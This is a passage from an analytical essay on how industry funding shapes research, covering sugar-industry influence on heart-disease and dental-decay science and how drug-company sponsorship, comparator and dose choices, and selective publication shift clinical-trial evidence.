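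The evidence of harm was also weaker than the word "cancer" suggests. Pover did not report any tumours in the rats. The ordinary feed contained cereal, soybean meal, fish meal and yeast, so it differed from the sugar diet in much more than starch. Pover had also not yet fed the germ-free rats a starch diet. The foundation partly disclosed the main result in a 1974 survey of its own research, which summarised the finding that triglycerides rose in ordinary rats fed sugar and fell in germ-free ones but listed no published paper.

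Ending the grant probably did little lasting harm to heart-disease research. Other laboratories have since fed rats diets of more than two-thirds sugar and found that their triglycerides rose, according to *Current WHO recommendation to reduce free sugar intake*, which also cautions against applying results from rodents to people. But researchers in the 1970s interested in sugar, bacteria and triglycerides lost an experiment that was nearly finished.

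### The National Caries Program

The industry did not deny that sugar damages teeth. In the sugar foundation's 1950 annual report, it said its aim was to find ways of controlling tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". This led to Project 269, the work on a vaccine and plaque-dissolving enzymes mentioned earlier. The foundation contributed only $12,000 to the project between 1967 and 1970, and the chocolate and confectionery industries paid most of its annual budget of $120,000. Government scientists had already tried a vaccine on hamsters without success, although an enzyme had shown some promise in rodents.

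Much more money was at stake in Washington. In 1966 the National Institute of Dental Research ("the dental institute"), a federal agency, began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. In 1968 the sugar foundation moved its headquarters close to the dental institute's parent agency, where the foundation's new president, Philip Ross, had run a grants section.

In October 1969 Ross convened a panel to advise the foundation on dental research. Eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee sat on it. The only one who didn't was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had singled out ordinary sugar as the worst cause of decay on smooth tooth surfaces. The foundation then sent the institute a report on what research was worth doing. Much of the wording in the institute's 1971 call for research proposals came from this report.

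Kearns and colleagues compared the two documents line by line and found that 78% of the foundation's submission had gone into the call. This material accounted for 110 of the 274 lines (40%) that described research priorities in the call. The institute copied about a third of those 110 lines word for word and paraphrased the rest. That is a remarkable amount for a government agency to take from an industry with a stake in the answer.

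The call included research on enzymes, a vaccine, food additives, fluoride and sealants (protective coatings for teeth), but not on a standard test of how much decay each food causes. Basil Bibby, a dental scientist who sat on both the institute's committee and the foundation's panel, had told a workshop in March 1970 that such a test would make it possible to warn parents about the worst snacks. Nobody at the workshop argued against developing one. The institute took up the test in 1977.

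The delay mattered because regulators could have used the test. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising decay-causing products to children, and in 1980 federal health planners proposed banning such products from schools. Both proposals failed. Lobbying by the food, advertising and broadcasting industries was a major reason, but people also cited the lack of a standard way to identify harmful foods. Bibby recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved "one or two small research grants" on the subject, compared with hundreds of generous awards for other work.

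But the industry may not have needed to persuade the institute. In September 1969, a month before the foundation's panel met, the institute's scientific director Richard Greulich told a foundation symposium that eliminating sugar would solve the problem but was impractical. The institute's committee settled on much the same priorities as the foundation in October, before the foundation submitted its report. Kearns and her colleagues do not know why the institute considered cutting sugar impractical, and they have no document explaining why the food test was missing from the call. Their documents come mostly from the files of one adviser to the foundation, and they could not interview the people involved.

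The programme's record was mixed. Enzyme mouth rinses did not work in people, and trials of phosphates added to food ended because the phosphates did not work. Sealants and fluoride applied to the teeth were more successful. A 1980 survey found that decay among children had fallen by more than 30% since the early 1970s, though 64% of children still had some. Advice to eat less sugar might have done better or worse, but this was harder to find out without a test of individual foods.

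The sugar cases therefore involve different kinds of influence:

| Case | What the sugar foundation did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project 226, 1965–67 | Paid $6,500, set the aim, supplied articles, received drafts | A slanted review |
| Project 259, 1968–70 | Paid $29,304, then let the grant end | A study that stopped, with no published paper |
| Project 269, 1967–70 | Paid $12,000 towards work on enzymes and a vaccine | Apparently competent research on a convenient question |
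| National Caries Program, 1969–71 | Advised the dental institute on its priorities | Mostly legitimate studies, with a gap in coverage |

The two dental cases are the closest to the invented disease in the first section. The Harvard review is the most famous case, but it is a poor example of using sound studies to shape a research agenda, because the fault was in how its authors weighed existing studies.

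### Was there a "sugar conspiracy"?

The 2016 discovery fitted an already popular story that industry money had pushed Americans towards low-fat diets and away from worrying about sugar. Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), two historians of public health, disputed that story in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, arguing that critics had stretched the comparison with tobacco too far and had judged scientists of the 1960s by later standards.

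Their best evidence is that the sugar industry paid for the review after Hegsted's group had just finished a study of diet and cholesterol, which found that saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had funded the study and was dismayed by the finding about saturated fat, which is found in foods such as butter. The sugar industry learned of these results before it paid for the review, according to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the university's announcement of the article. Hegsted published the fat findings in 1965, and they led to a formula for predicting cholesterol levels that bears his name, according to Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory*.

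This is what we would expect if the foundation had practised selection (paying scientists who already study a convenient question) rather than steering (paying them to switch to one). Hegsted had reached his view on fat before the foundation paid him for the review, and he had published results that hurt an earlier sponsor, so the $6,500 probably did not change his mind. It might have made him harsher towards the studies of sugar, or led him to spend more pages rebutting them, since Hickson had asked for that emphasis.

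Johns and Oppenheimer also point out that the case against fat did not depend on Harvard. The American Heart Association had already advised all Americans to limit saturated fat, and the Framingham Heart Study had supplied some of the evidence. Yudkin's theory had much less support. In *Science AMA Series* (2023), a record of questions he answered online in 2018, Johns adds that European researchers in the 1950s and 1960s sometimes called the fat theory the "American" one, a little disparagingly. He thinks the prestige of American science after the war helped the theory spread, an explanation that does not require sugar money.

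There is some doubt about whether that support was independent. According to *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a history that argues a case against the industry, the sugar foundation began funding both Stare and Ancel Keys, the fat theory's leading advocate, in 1944. Harvard's relationship with the industry therefore began before the review. But the early grant the history describes to Stare's department was for research on tooth decay, and the 1944 grant to Keys does not show why he later blamed fat and is even weaker evidence about Framingham.

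Finally, Johns and Oppenheimer argue that industry funding was normal. Food companies supported scientists on both sides of the dispute, and journals did not yet require authors to disclose such money. The National Dairy Council paid for key studies behind the theory that dairy fat was dangerous. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Some Context For That NYT Sugar Article* notes that a well-known analysis finding no link between saturated fat and heart disease also acknowledged the council's support.

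Industry funding was common, which is a good reason not to treat Hegsted as a villain but only weak evidence that the funding had little effect on science. Readers of the review could not allow for a payment they did not know about. If most nutrition researchers took food-industry money, the total effect on the field could have been larger than any single project suggests. The influence of rival industries might have cancelled out on fat and sugar, where their interests conflicted, but it is unlikely to have done so on questions that none of them wanted studied.

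### The answer from Kearns and colleagues

In their 2018 letter *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz replied that Johns and Oppenheimer had relied on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary instead of the team's peer-reviewed papers. They had found that the Harvard authors used a double standard. They argued that Hegsted's earlier opinions and his unfavourable results for other sponsors had no bearing on that finding, and that scientists in the 1960s were already supposed to apply objective criteria. They denied having concluded that the review meaningfully shaped dietary science and policy.

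Johns and Oppenheimer answered in the same issue that authors are responsible for what they tell journalists. Members of the team had told reporters that the "very influential review" helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades" and delayed a scientific consensus for just as long. Kearns had also told her university's press office that the review helped shape public opinion and scientists' view of how to evaluate dietary risks. Even the summary of the 2016 paper described a research programme that had "successfully cast doubt" on the hazards of sugar. The team's evidence supports the narrower claim in its letter, not the broader one reported in the news.

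Much of the dispute comes from the two sides asking different questions. Kearns and her colleagues ask whether the review was biased, which requires only comparing how its authors treated each body of evidence. Johns and Oppenheimer ask whether sugar money caused the bias, which also depends on what Hegsted already believed, since the authors might have written a similarly slanted review without it. They note that reviews of the period usually mixed published results with the author's opinions, and that this is partly why medicine later adopted systematic reviews, which have explicit rules for finding and judging studies.

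The Sugar Association conceded in 2016 that the foundation should have been more open about its research, but noted that disclosure was not then the norm. Scientific American reported that the association found it "challenging" to comment on old events and on documents it had never seen. The association also maintained that sugar has no unique role in heart disease. Its concession addresses the charge of secrecy but not whether the review treated the evidence fairly.

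### What the money changed

The evidence of intent is strong for the Harvard review and for tooth decay. Hickson wrote that he wanted to refute the industry's critics, and the foundation said in its annual report that it aimed to control decay without cutting sugar. The evidence is weaker for Project 259, where we have only a one-word verdict and a suspicious date. The 1954 speech shows a commercial hope but not yet a plan to influence science.

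It is less clear that the industry changed the research agenda. In heart disease, Project 226 produced no new experiments, and Hegsted did not have to change his subject to write it. Ending Project 259 did remove a study, but the foundation had also started it. The best case for a changed agenda is the National Caries Program, where we can compare the industry's text with the government's and see that a subject was dropped between a workshop and a call for proposals. Even there, the institute's leaders had taken the industry's side on cutting sugar independently, or at least before the documented attempts to influence the programme.

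The evidence that sugar money changed the conclusions of heart-disease science is weak. The fat theory had eclipsed Yudkin's by the 1980s, according to *The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health*, but it already had official support when the sugar-funded review appeared. Walter Willett, a Harvard nutrition researcher who thinks the low-fat campaign was a mistake, told The Verge that it came mostly from well-intentioned people who did not pay attention to the data, and that the sugar industry was not the main driver. In 1977, *Dietary Goals for the United States*, a Senate committee report, still urged Americans to eat less sugar as well as less saturated fat.

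The review may still have had a modest effect. It appeared in one of the most respected medical journals, and a scientist who wanted to dismiss the sugar theory could cite it without knowing who had paid. Counting how often later committees and textbooks relied on it to dismiss the theory would help measure that effect.

Later accounts have often skipped this step. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review that disputes the cholesterol theory, states that the industry told the Harvard researchers which competing papers to "deal with", but that quotation does not come from the 2016 paper it relies on. The review acknowledges that some historians think the industry only exploited an existing bias, yet it still blames the collaboration for skewed dietary guidelines and the spread of sugary low-fat foods. The original documents do not support a claim that large. Retellings like this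 are also selective evidence, since they reach readers who want to believe that fat does not cause heart disease.

Current evidence partly supports both sides of the old argument. CSPI's *Both saturated fat and sugar promote heart disease, despite industry lobbying*, a statement from a consumer group, stresses that the discovery does not undermine major health authorities' advice to replace saturated fats with polyunsaturated ones. Kearns and her colleagues cite the US government's 2015 dietary advisers for the view that sugar raises triglycerides, a risk factor for heart disease. Scientists still dispute how much sugar is too much and how far it does harm beyond its calories. The Harvard researchers' advice about fat has held up better than their claim that no other dietary change was needed.

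## How does a drug company get a favourable answer from a well-run trial?

Unlike the sugar industry, a drug company has to pay for research on its product, because regulators want evidence that a drug works before they let anyone sell it. The standard evidence is a randomised trial, in which researchers recruit patients with a disease and use chance to decide who gets the new drug and who gets the comparator. With enough patients, the two groups will be much alike in age, how ill they are and anything else that might matter, so a clear difference in how they fare almost certainly comes from the treatment. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who is taking which treatment.

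A company that pays for a trial usually helps decide which treatments to compare, which patients may join, how long the trial runs and what to measure. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 trials in leading medical journals that companies had paid for in full. Companies helped design 92% of the trials, and academic authors helped design 84%. Only 80 of the 200 lead academic authors answered a survey, and 29 of those said that academics had the final say on the design. The sample left out trials with no academic author, so companies probably have even more control over the trials they fund as a whole.

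Drug company trials are not generally sloppy. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers, which mostly compared company-sponsored studies with others. It found no difference on most standard checks for bias, and the companies' studies did better on blinding.

### Two invented drugs

Suppose drugs A and B treat the same disease equally well, each helping 60% of patients at full dose and 45% at a low dose. A's maker runs a trial that gives 400 patients full-dose A and another 400 low-dose B. In the trial, 240 patients improve on A and 180 on B. If full-dose A and low-dose B worked equally well, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 trials. B's maker then runs the reverse trial, comparing full-dose B with low-dose A.

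| Trial | Patients helped by A | Patients helped by B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by A's maker | 240 of 400 (full dose) | 180 of 400 (low dose) | A is better |
| Run by B's maker | 180 of 400 (low dose) | 240 of 400 (full dose) | B is better |
| Not run by anyone | 240 of 400 (full dose) | 240 of 400 (full dose) | No difference |

Both companies' trials are sound, provided that their reports state the doses. Each correctly measures the difference between the treatments its patients took. About 99 in 100 repeats of either trial would find a significant difference in the same direction, so replication would confirm both results. They seem to conflict only because "A beat B" leaves out the dose. A careful reader of both papers could tell that the drugs are equally good and that the dose matters, but a doctor who had seen only one would confidently prescribe the wrong drug, or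 at least choose a drug for the wrong reason.

Someone who added up the two trials and ignored the doses would find a tie, with each drug helping 420 of 800 patients, and would be right by luck. But if A's maker ran four such trials and B's maker ran one, A would have helped 57% of patients (1,140 of 2,000) and B 48% (960 of 2,000), and A would look better only because its maker had paid for more trials. Neither company has much reason to pay for the trial in the last row, which would probably end in a tie.

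### The antipsychotic trials

Something similar happened with second-generation antipsychotics, the newer schizophrenia drugs, most of which came onto the market in the 1990s. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared these drugs directly. Drug companies had put money into 33 of them. Heres and colleagues blanked out the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials and asked two doctors who did not know the sponsors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors never disagreed about the winner, which was the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, 19 favoured the sponsor's drug.

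Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, paid for five US trials comparing it with risperidone, and olanzapine won all five. Janssen, which makes risperidone, paid for four trials of the same two drugs, and risperidone won three, according to a newspaper account, Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?* The two drugs can't each be better than the other for the same patients at the same doses. Either some of the conclusions were wrong, or they applied more narrowly than they seemed to.

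The 90% figure has no baseline, because the two doctors did not rate the nine trials that had no company money. They also saw only abstracts, where authors have a lot of freedom in what to mention, so the figure mixes the effects of design and presentation. Two of the researchers then read the full reports of the sponsored trials and found features that might have helped the sponsor in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the reporting. But they knew who had sponsored each trial and were looking for such features, which makes them easier to find. Heres and colleagues called their analysis speculative, because only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could show whether that feature had mattered. They thought most of the features were subtle and not intended to mislead.

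Some of the wins were probably real. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants, regardless of sponsor, and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone and three other drugs. Lilly's perfect record may therefore be partly due to its drug, although the pooled estimate also depends on the doses the sponsors chose. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* compared how many patients stopped taking their drug for any reason, and found that the trials did not favour the sponsor's drug on average. This measure is harder to present flatteringly than a symptom score, and sponsors may have had less influence over it. The finding does not rule out the kind of effect Heres and colleagues described, which concerned the conclusions of abstracts.

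### The choices that decide the answer

A placebo is usually the easiest comparator for a drug to beat. The FDA approved eight second-generation antipsychotics based on 24 short trials against placebo, according to *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*. In one of these trials, researchers compared 33 patients on aripiprazole with 35 on placebo. They also gave another 33 patients haloperidol, an older drug, but groups of that size are far too small to show which of two working drugs is better. Beating a placebo shows that a drug works, but a doctor choosing between several working drugs needs to know how they compare with each other.

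A sponsor can also choose a weak active treatment as the comparison. James Lind Library's *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties about the relative merits* describes 63 trials in patients with highly active disease. In 54 of them, the comparison group got a placebo or a treatment that researchers already knew to be ineffective. As a result, 9,224 patients went without treatment that might have helped them. A drug that does well in such a trial may be no better than what a good doctor was already prescribing.

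If the rival is a good drug, its dose matters, as in the invented example. By the mid-1990s several studies had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses caused more side effects, such as stiffness and tremor, without working any better. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg, but competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, and several allowed up to 12 mg. A year-long comparison with ziprasidone, presented at a psychiatric conference in 2003, excluded the 4 mg dose that Heres and colleagues considered the best. Other trials gave too little olanzapine, capping it at 15 mg a day although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

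The choice of patients can favour a drug in ways that are harder to see. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several of its rivals went into trials against it, so some volunteers had probably already tried it without success. Including them would make risperidone look worse than it is. Heres and colleagues found that researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients. In a 1998 trial sponsored by risperidone's maker, the comparator was clozapine, which doctors value for patients who have not responded to any other drug. The trial was meant to study those patients, but it also admitted people who had stopped earlier drugs because of side effects. They might have done well on any drug they could tolerate, which would hide clozapine's advantage. The average clozapine dose was also below 400 mg a day, although other researchers had found 600 or even 900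 mg very effective in patients who had not responded to other drugs.

The length of a trial matters because schizophrenia often lasts for decades. The aripiprazole trial lasted four weeks, and most of the 278 trials in *Updating the Comparative Evidence on Second‐Generation Antipsychotic Use With Schizophrenia* lasted 8 to 12 weeks. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone gradually but not the dose of olanzapine, which gives olanzapine an early advantage that matters more in a short trial. Long trials can also mislead. In the year-long comparison of ziprasidone and risperidone, only patients who had responded in the first phase went on to the second, so the later results came from people who were already doing well. This is a sensible way to study relapse, but it is much less useful for estimating how many patients a drug helps in the first place.

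Sponsors also choose what the trial measures. Researchers often can't wait for the outcome that matters most, such as death, so they use a surrogate, such as a blood test result that they expect to predict it. Erythropoietin is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Researchers had convincingly shown that it prevents anaemia in cancer patients, but some kept testing it against placebo for the same purpose, the James Lind Library reports. Anaemia matters to patients, but the drug's effect on survival was still uncertain more than 20 years after its approval in 1989. More trials measuring anaemia could not settle that question, even if their results were correct. A surrogate can also improve while the outcome that matters gets worse, as happened with some drugs for irregular heart rhythm.

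Weight gain is a more everyday example. Olanzapine is very likely to cause it, while aripiprazole has little effect on weight. Heres and colleagues doubted the value of a weight trial between a drug known to cause little weight gain and one known to cause a lot, since everyone could predict the result. Their collection included a comparison of the long-term weight effects of aripiprazole and olanzapine, which seems to fit this description and was one of two studies they cited for high methodological standards. Such a trial can still measure the size of the difference, and a patient might want to know whether it is 2 kg or 10 kg.

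The last choice arises when a company wants to show only that its drug is about as good as a rival's. It can then run a non-inferiority trial, which succeeds if the results rule out the new drug being worse by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand. In the ziprasidone trial, the threshold was just over 60% of the effect of risperidone, which Heres and colleagues thought far too generous.

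Suppose that risperidone lowers a patient's symptom score by 20 points. If a new drug has to keep at least 60% of that effect, it can be up to 8 points worse. If the trial finds that it is 4 points worse, with a margin of error of 3 points either way, the company can report that it is non-inferior, although the same figures show that it is worse. Recruiting more patients makes this easier, because it reduces the margin of error. Of 57 industry-funded trials that set out to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 had favourable results, according to *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015). Generous thresholds may explain some of these results, but companies probably also prefer to run such trials when they already have good reason to think the drugs are similar.

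### The comparisons that companies leave out

Companies also choose which trials to run. Lathyris and colleagues (2010), in *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials*, examined how often large companies test their products against anyone else's. They looked at 577 randomised trials registered in 2006 by the 15 companies that had sponsored the most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. In 67% of the trials, a single company owned everything being compared.

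| Type of comparison | Trials | Share in which one company owned every treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Against placebo | 187 | 89% |
| Different doses or ways of giving the same treatment | 105 | 81% |
| Against another active treatment | 285 | 47% |

About half of the trials (292 of 577) compared a treatment with placebo or with another version of itself. Rival companies jointly sponsored only 18 trials comparing their treatments. There may have been more head-to-head trials than that, because a company can test a rival's drug without the rival's help, as the makers of antipsychotics did, but very few had a sponsor on each side to argue over the dose. Lathyris and colleagues concluded that each company's research agenda was "strongly focused on its own products", which makes it hard to learn how treatments for the same condition compare.

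Other funders also avoid testing one drug against another. *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations* covered 233 registered drug trials for children with conditions such as autism, epilepsy and depression, and only 25 of them used an active drug as the comparator. It also found that 61 of the 84 drugs in these trials had been studied only by industry or only by other funders. A parent who wanted to compare a company's new drug with an old one would often find that different funders had studied them, for different reasons and usually against placebo.

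The US government spent $43 million on one of the missing comparisons, a trial called CATIE, partly to check earlier trials sponsored by drug companies, *Scientific American* reported. Doctors had largely moved to the newer antipsychotics, which cost up to ten times as much as the old ones. CATIE compared four of the newer drugs with perphenazine, an older one. Perphenazine relieved symptoms about as well as three of the four, according to Bower in *Meds Alert*. No company had much to gain from finding this out, since perphenazine was off patent and the makers of the newer drugs could only lose by it.

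The Lathyris figures are two decades old, and the mix of sponsors has changed since. In neurology and psychiatry, industry's share of drug trials fell from 45% in 2002 to 27% in 2023, while universities' share doubled, according to *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)*. Companies still sponsor most phase 1 to 3 trials, which normally come before approval.

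Unpublished trials are a different problem. Four of the 24 trials behind the antipsychotic approvals, for example, were unpublished. Trial registration is meant to expose such cases by creating a public record of each trial before its results are known.

### The defence of these designs

Companies have a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. A drug usually reaches a large trial only after smaller studies have gone well, so it would be strange if new drugs lost half of their large trials. Some doctors hold that researchers should enrol a patient only when there is substantial uncertainty about which treatment would benefit that patient more, a rule that Heres and colleagues call the uncertainty principle. If every trial followed it strictly, new treatments should win about as often as they lose. But a trial with even odds is not always the most useful one. If early results make it 80%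 likely that a drug works, doctors may still need a large trial to find out how well it works and what harm it does, and they would learn little from an even-odds trial of a drug that nobody wanted to prescribe. However, the patients on placebo in the 80% trial would probably be getting the worse treatment, which the rule is meant to prevent.

This argument works better for placebo trials than for trials between rivals. Lilly may have had good reason to expect olanzapine to beat risperidone, and Janssen to expect the reverse, but they can't both have been right about the same comparison. If each was right about the trial it designed, much of the difference in results came from the designs.

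Regulators also require some of these designs. Ten of the academics who answered the survey by Rasmussen and colleagues said that a drug regulator had the main say over the comparator or outcome, or the final say on the design. Only two of the ten published papers mentioned this, so readers may blame sponsors for decisions that were not theirs. There is also a good scientific reason to include a placebo, because if two active drugs do equally well without one, the trial alone can't show whether both worked or neither did. But a regulator mainly has to decide whether a drug is effective and safe enough to sell, and a trial that answers that question may not help a doctor who has to choose between five approved drugs.

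The doses are also sometimes defensible. Many sponsors followed the rival manufacturer's package insert, which allowed high doses of risperidone, and the earliest trials began before researchers knew the best range. Independently funded trials face disputes over dose too. Critics of CATIE argued that it had used too little of some drugs, according to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*. The average dose of ziprasidone was about 113 mg a day, 30% below the 160 mg usually considered equivalent to the olanzapine dose in the trial. Perphenazine, whose good showing was the main surprise, was also at the low end of its range.

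Heres and colleagues, whose figures are the best-known evidence against sponsored trials, also found that many of these trials met high standards and often used better methods than independent ones. The nine independent trials in their collection had between nine and 113 patients in each group, often too few to detect a real difference. A Lilly medical director told Gulf News that conflicting results do not cancel each other out, because they help doctors to understand the strengths of different drugs. The invented trials of A and B would help doctors in this way if they read them side by side and noticed the doses, but busy doctors reading abstracts would learn much less.

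Drummond Rennie, then deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, wanted an independent agency to say where trials were needed. Heres and colleagues doubted that public money could cover every question about schizophrenia, and preferred to improve the trials companies already pay for. Among other things, they suggested that a sponsor ask the rival manufacturer which dose of its drug to use and how quickly to raise it. In the invented example, A's maker would then have tested full-dose A against full-dose B and found no difference.

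## How much does sponsorship shift the evidence on drugs as a whole?

The antipsychotic trials show how a sponsor's drug can appear better, but they cover one class of drugs for one illness. To see how far company money shifts the evidence more broadly, researchers compare industry-funded studies with other studies across many drugs. The difference in results or conclusions is called the sponsorship effect. It is fairly easy to measure, but its causes are much harder to separate. A company may get favorable results more often because it has the better drug, because it chose an easy comparison, or because it never published its unfavorable trials.

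### The Cochrane review

The usual starting point is the review of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices mentioned in the last section, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017 for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They pooled results from the papers that reported the same outcome in a comparable way. Bero, one of the reviewers, writes in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that the main calculation drew on 25 papers covering almost 3,000 studies.

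Lundh and colleagues report their results as risk ratios. A risk ratio is how often something happens in one group divided by how often it happens in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Papers pooled | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
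| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms is close to useless because its interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results to almost three times as many. The last row shows that industry studies were also less likely to have conclusions that matched their results, so a doctor who reads only the conclusions gets an even more favourable impression of the product.

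Bad methods do not seem to explain the gap, since the industry studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks. Lundh and colleagues therefore attributed it to biases that the standard assessment tools cannot explain. We should expect this if sponsors influence results through trial design, because these tools check whether a trial answered its question properly. A trial of full-dose A against low-dose B, as in the invented example, could get the top rating. The tools also cannot assess an unpublished trial, because there is no report to rate.

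Sergio Sismondo, a philosopher who worked on the previous edition of the review, told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ that a company that wants its product to look safe can, for example, design a study that compares it with one that has known harms.

The reviewers concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, a stronger claim than their data support. The two groups of studies they compared differed in much more than funding, including which drugs they tested and what they tested them against. A ratio of 1.27 could come entirely from companies testing better drugs. It could also be an average of a larger distortion in some fields and none in others.

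The review's search ended in 2015, although Bero was still using its figures at the National Academies workshop in 2023. Newer research tries to make fairer comparisons by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same treatment for the same condition. Researchers divide the odds ratio from the commercially funded trials by the odds ratio from the others. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, by Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, uses the same measure to review earlier studies of this kind. The COMFIT database, described in an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, contains almost 5,000 trials grouped by meta-analysis. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them, the ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. By the usual convention, this means that the commercially funded trials reported somewhat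 larger benefits.

The 10% shift in the odds ratio measures a change in the size of the estimated benefit, while the 27% rise measures how much more often results were favourable. Even a small exaggeration of the benefit can make many borderline trials statistically significant, and so produce many more favourable results. More than a third of the trials in the database did not report who had funded them, which limits any estimate based on it.

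### Head-to-head trials from one year

If companies get favorable results mainly because they test against placebo, the gap should shrink in trials that compare active treatments. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco and colleagues took a random half of the trial reports published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared two or more drugs or biological products in at least 100 patients. Companies had funded 182 of these trials, and those 182 included 82% of the patients.

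The new treatment got a favourable result in 83% of the industry trials and 59% of the trials funded only by nonprofit bodies, a risk ratio of about 1.4. The gap was therefore at least as large as the one in the Cochrane review, even without a placebo comparison. Some of the gap came from non-inferiority and equivalence designs, which industry used more often and which produced favourable results 88% of the time, against 68% for trials that tried to show superiority. After adjusting for design and trial size, Flacco and colleagues still found that the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds ratios run higher than risk ratios when the outcome is common, so 2.8 does not mean a much bigger effect than the risk ratio of 1.4.

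The companies had still chosen the rival, the dose and the patients in these trials. Flacco and colleagues offered four possible explanations for the industry trials' greater success, but said it was impossible to weigh them against each other. Industry trials might be more rigorous and so more successful. Companies might also fund large trials only when smaller ones have gone well, choose weak comparators or outcomes, or leave their failures unpublished. Here too, rival manufacturers seldom funded trials together, doing so in only three of the 319.

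*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, a smaller study of trials of biological drugs, hints that the type of comparator accounts for part of the gap. The main result was positive in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of those with no declared industry funding, a difference of 18 percentage points. The difference was 14 points among trials with an active comparator and 9 points among those with a placebo or no comparator. Neither smaller gap was statistically significant, but only 37 of the 157 trials had no such funding, so the subgroups are too small to show that the gap had disappeared.

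### The same two drugs with different sponsors

Researchers can keep the choice of drugs from affecting the comparison between funders by looking at trials of the same two drugs. Oostrom did this for antidepressants and antipsychotics in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). For example, the drug company Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Wyeth alone, but in only one of the three with other funding.

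Oostrom used 509 published randomised, double-blind trials. The antidepressant paroxetine illustrates her method. In trials involving its maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded and 31% of those on placebo did, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine and placebo is the difference between the two leads, or 14 points.

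She then combined all the pairs on a standardised scale. On average, a drug beat the placebo, or the least effective treatment in trials without a placebo, by 0.35 standard deviations. The maker's involvement added 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average lead, and made the drug 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in its trial.

The effect was 0.25 where she could compare one company's trials only with another company's, and 0.16 where some of the trials had no industry funding. This is consistent with each sponsor pushing results in its own favor. For antipsychotics alone the effect was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That is a reason for caution about the 90% figure for antipsychotic abstracts, although antipsychotics made up only about a quarter of her data. The overall effect also fell to 0.10 when she weighted trials by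 number of patients, so small trials account for a good part of it.

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to publication bias, meaning that researchers or sponsors are more likely to publish some results than others. Among treatments tested with their maker's involvement, the better a drug did, the more likely the trial was to be published. There was almost no such link for the other treatments.

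Selective publication can make a drug look better than an equally effective rival. Suppose that two drugs each help half of the patients who take them, and that every trial gives each drug to 100 people. Chance alone will often put one drug several percentage points ahead. If one manufacturer runs four such trials and publishes only the one most favorable to its drug, that drug will be ahead in the published trial about 15 times out of 16, by an average of 7 percentage points. The rival manufacturer can do the same, and neither has to design a bad trial or alter any results.

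Nobody knows how many trials are missing. Oostrom had data from 77 unpublished ones. To estimate how many others there might be, she checked 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in her collection. This suggests that about three more trials existed for every one she had. She then tried different assumptions about the missing trials.

| Assumption | Share of the sponsorship effect that publication bias explains |
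|---|---|
| The 77 unpublished trials are the only ones missing | about 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four unpublished trials | about 50% |
| Each trial in the whole collection stands for four that someone ran | about 90% |

The last row depends on a guess that the missing trials turned out like the 77 she found, and she calls the exercise back-of-the-envelope. Some of the registered trials may also have ended early or never started, which would leave fewer hidden results than she assumes. Publication bias probably explains a large part of the effect, but the numbers only support putting its share at roughly between a fifth and nine tenths.

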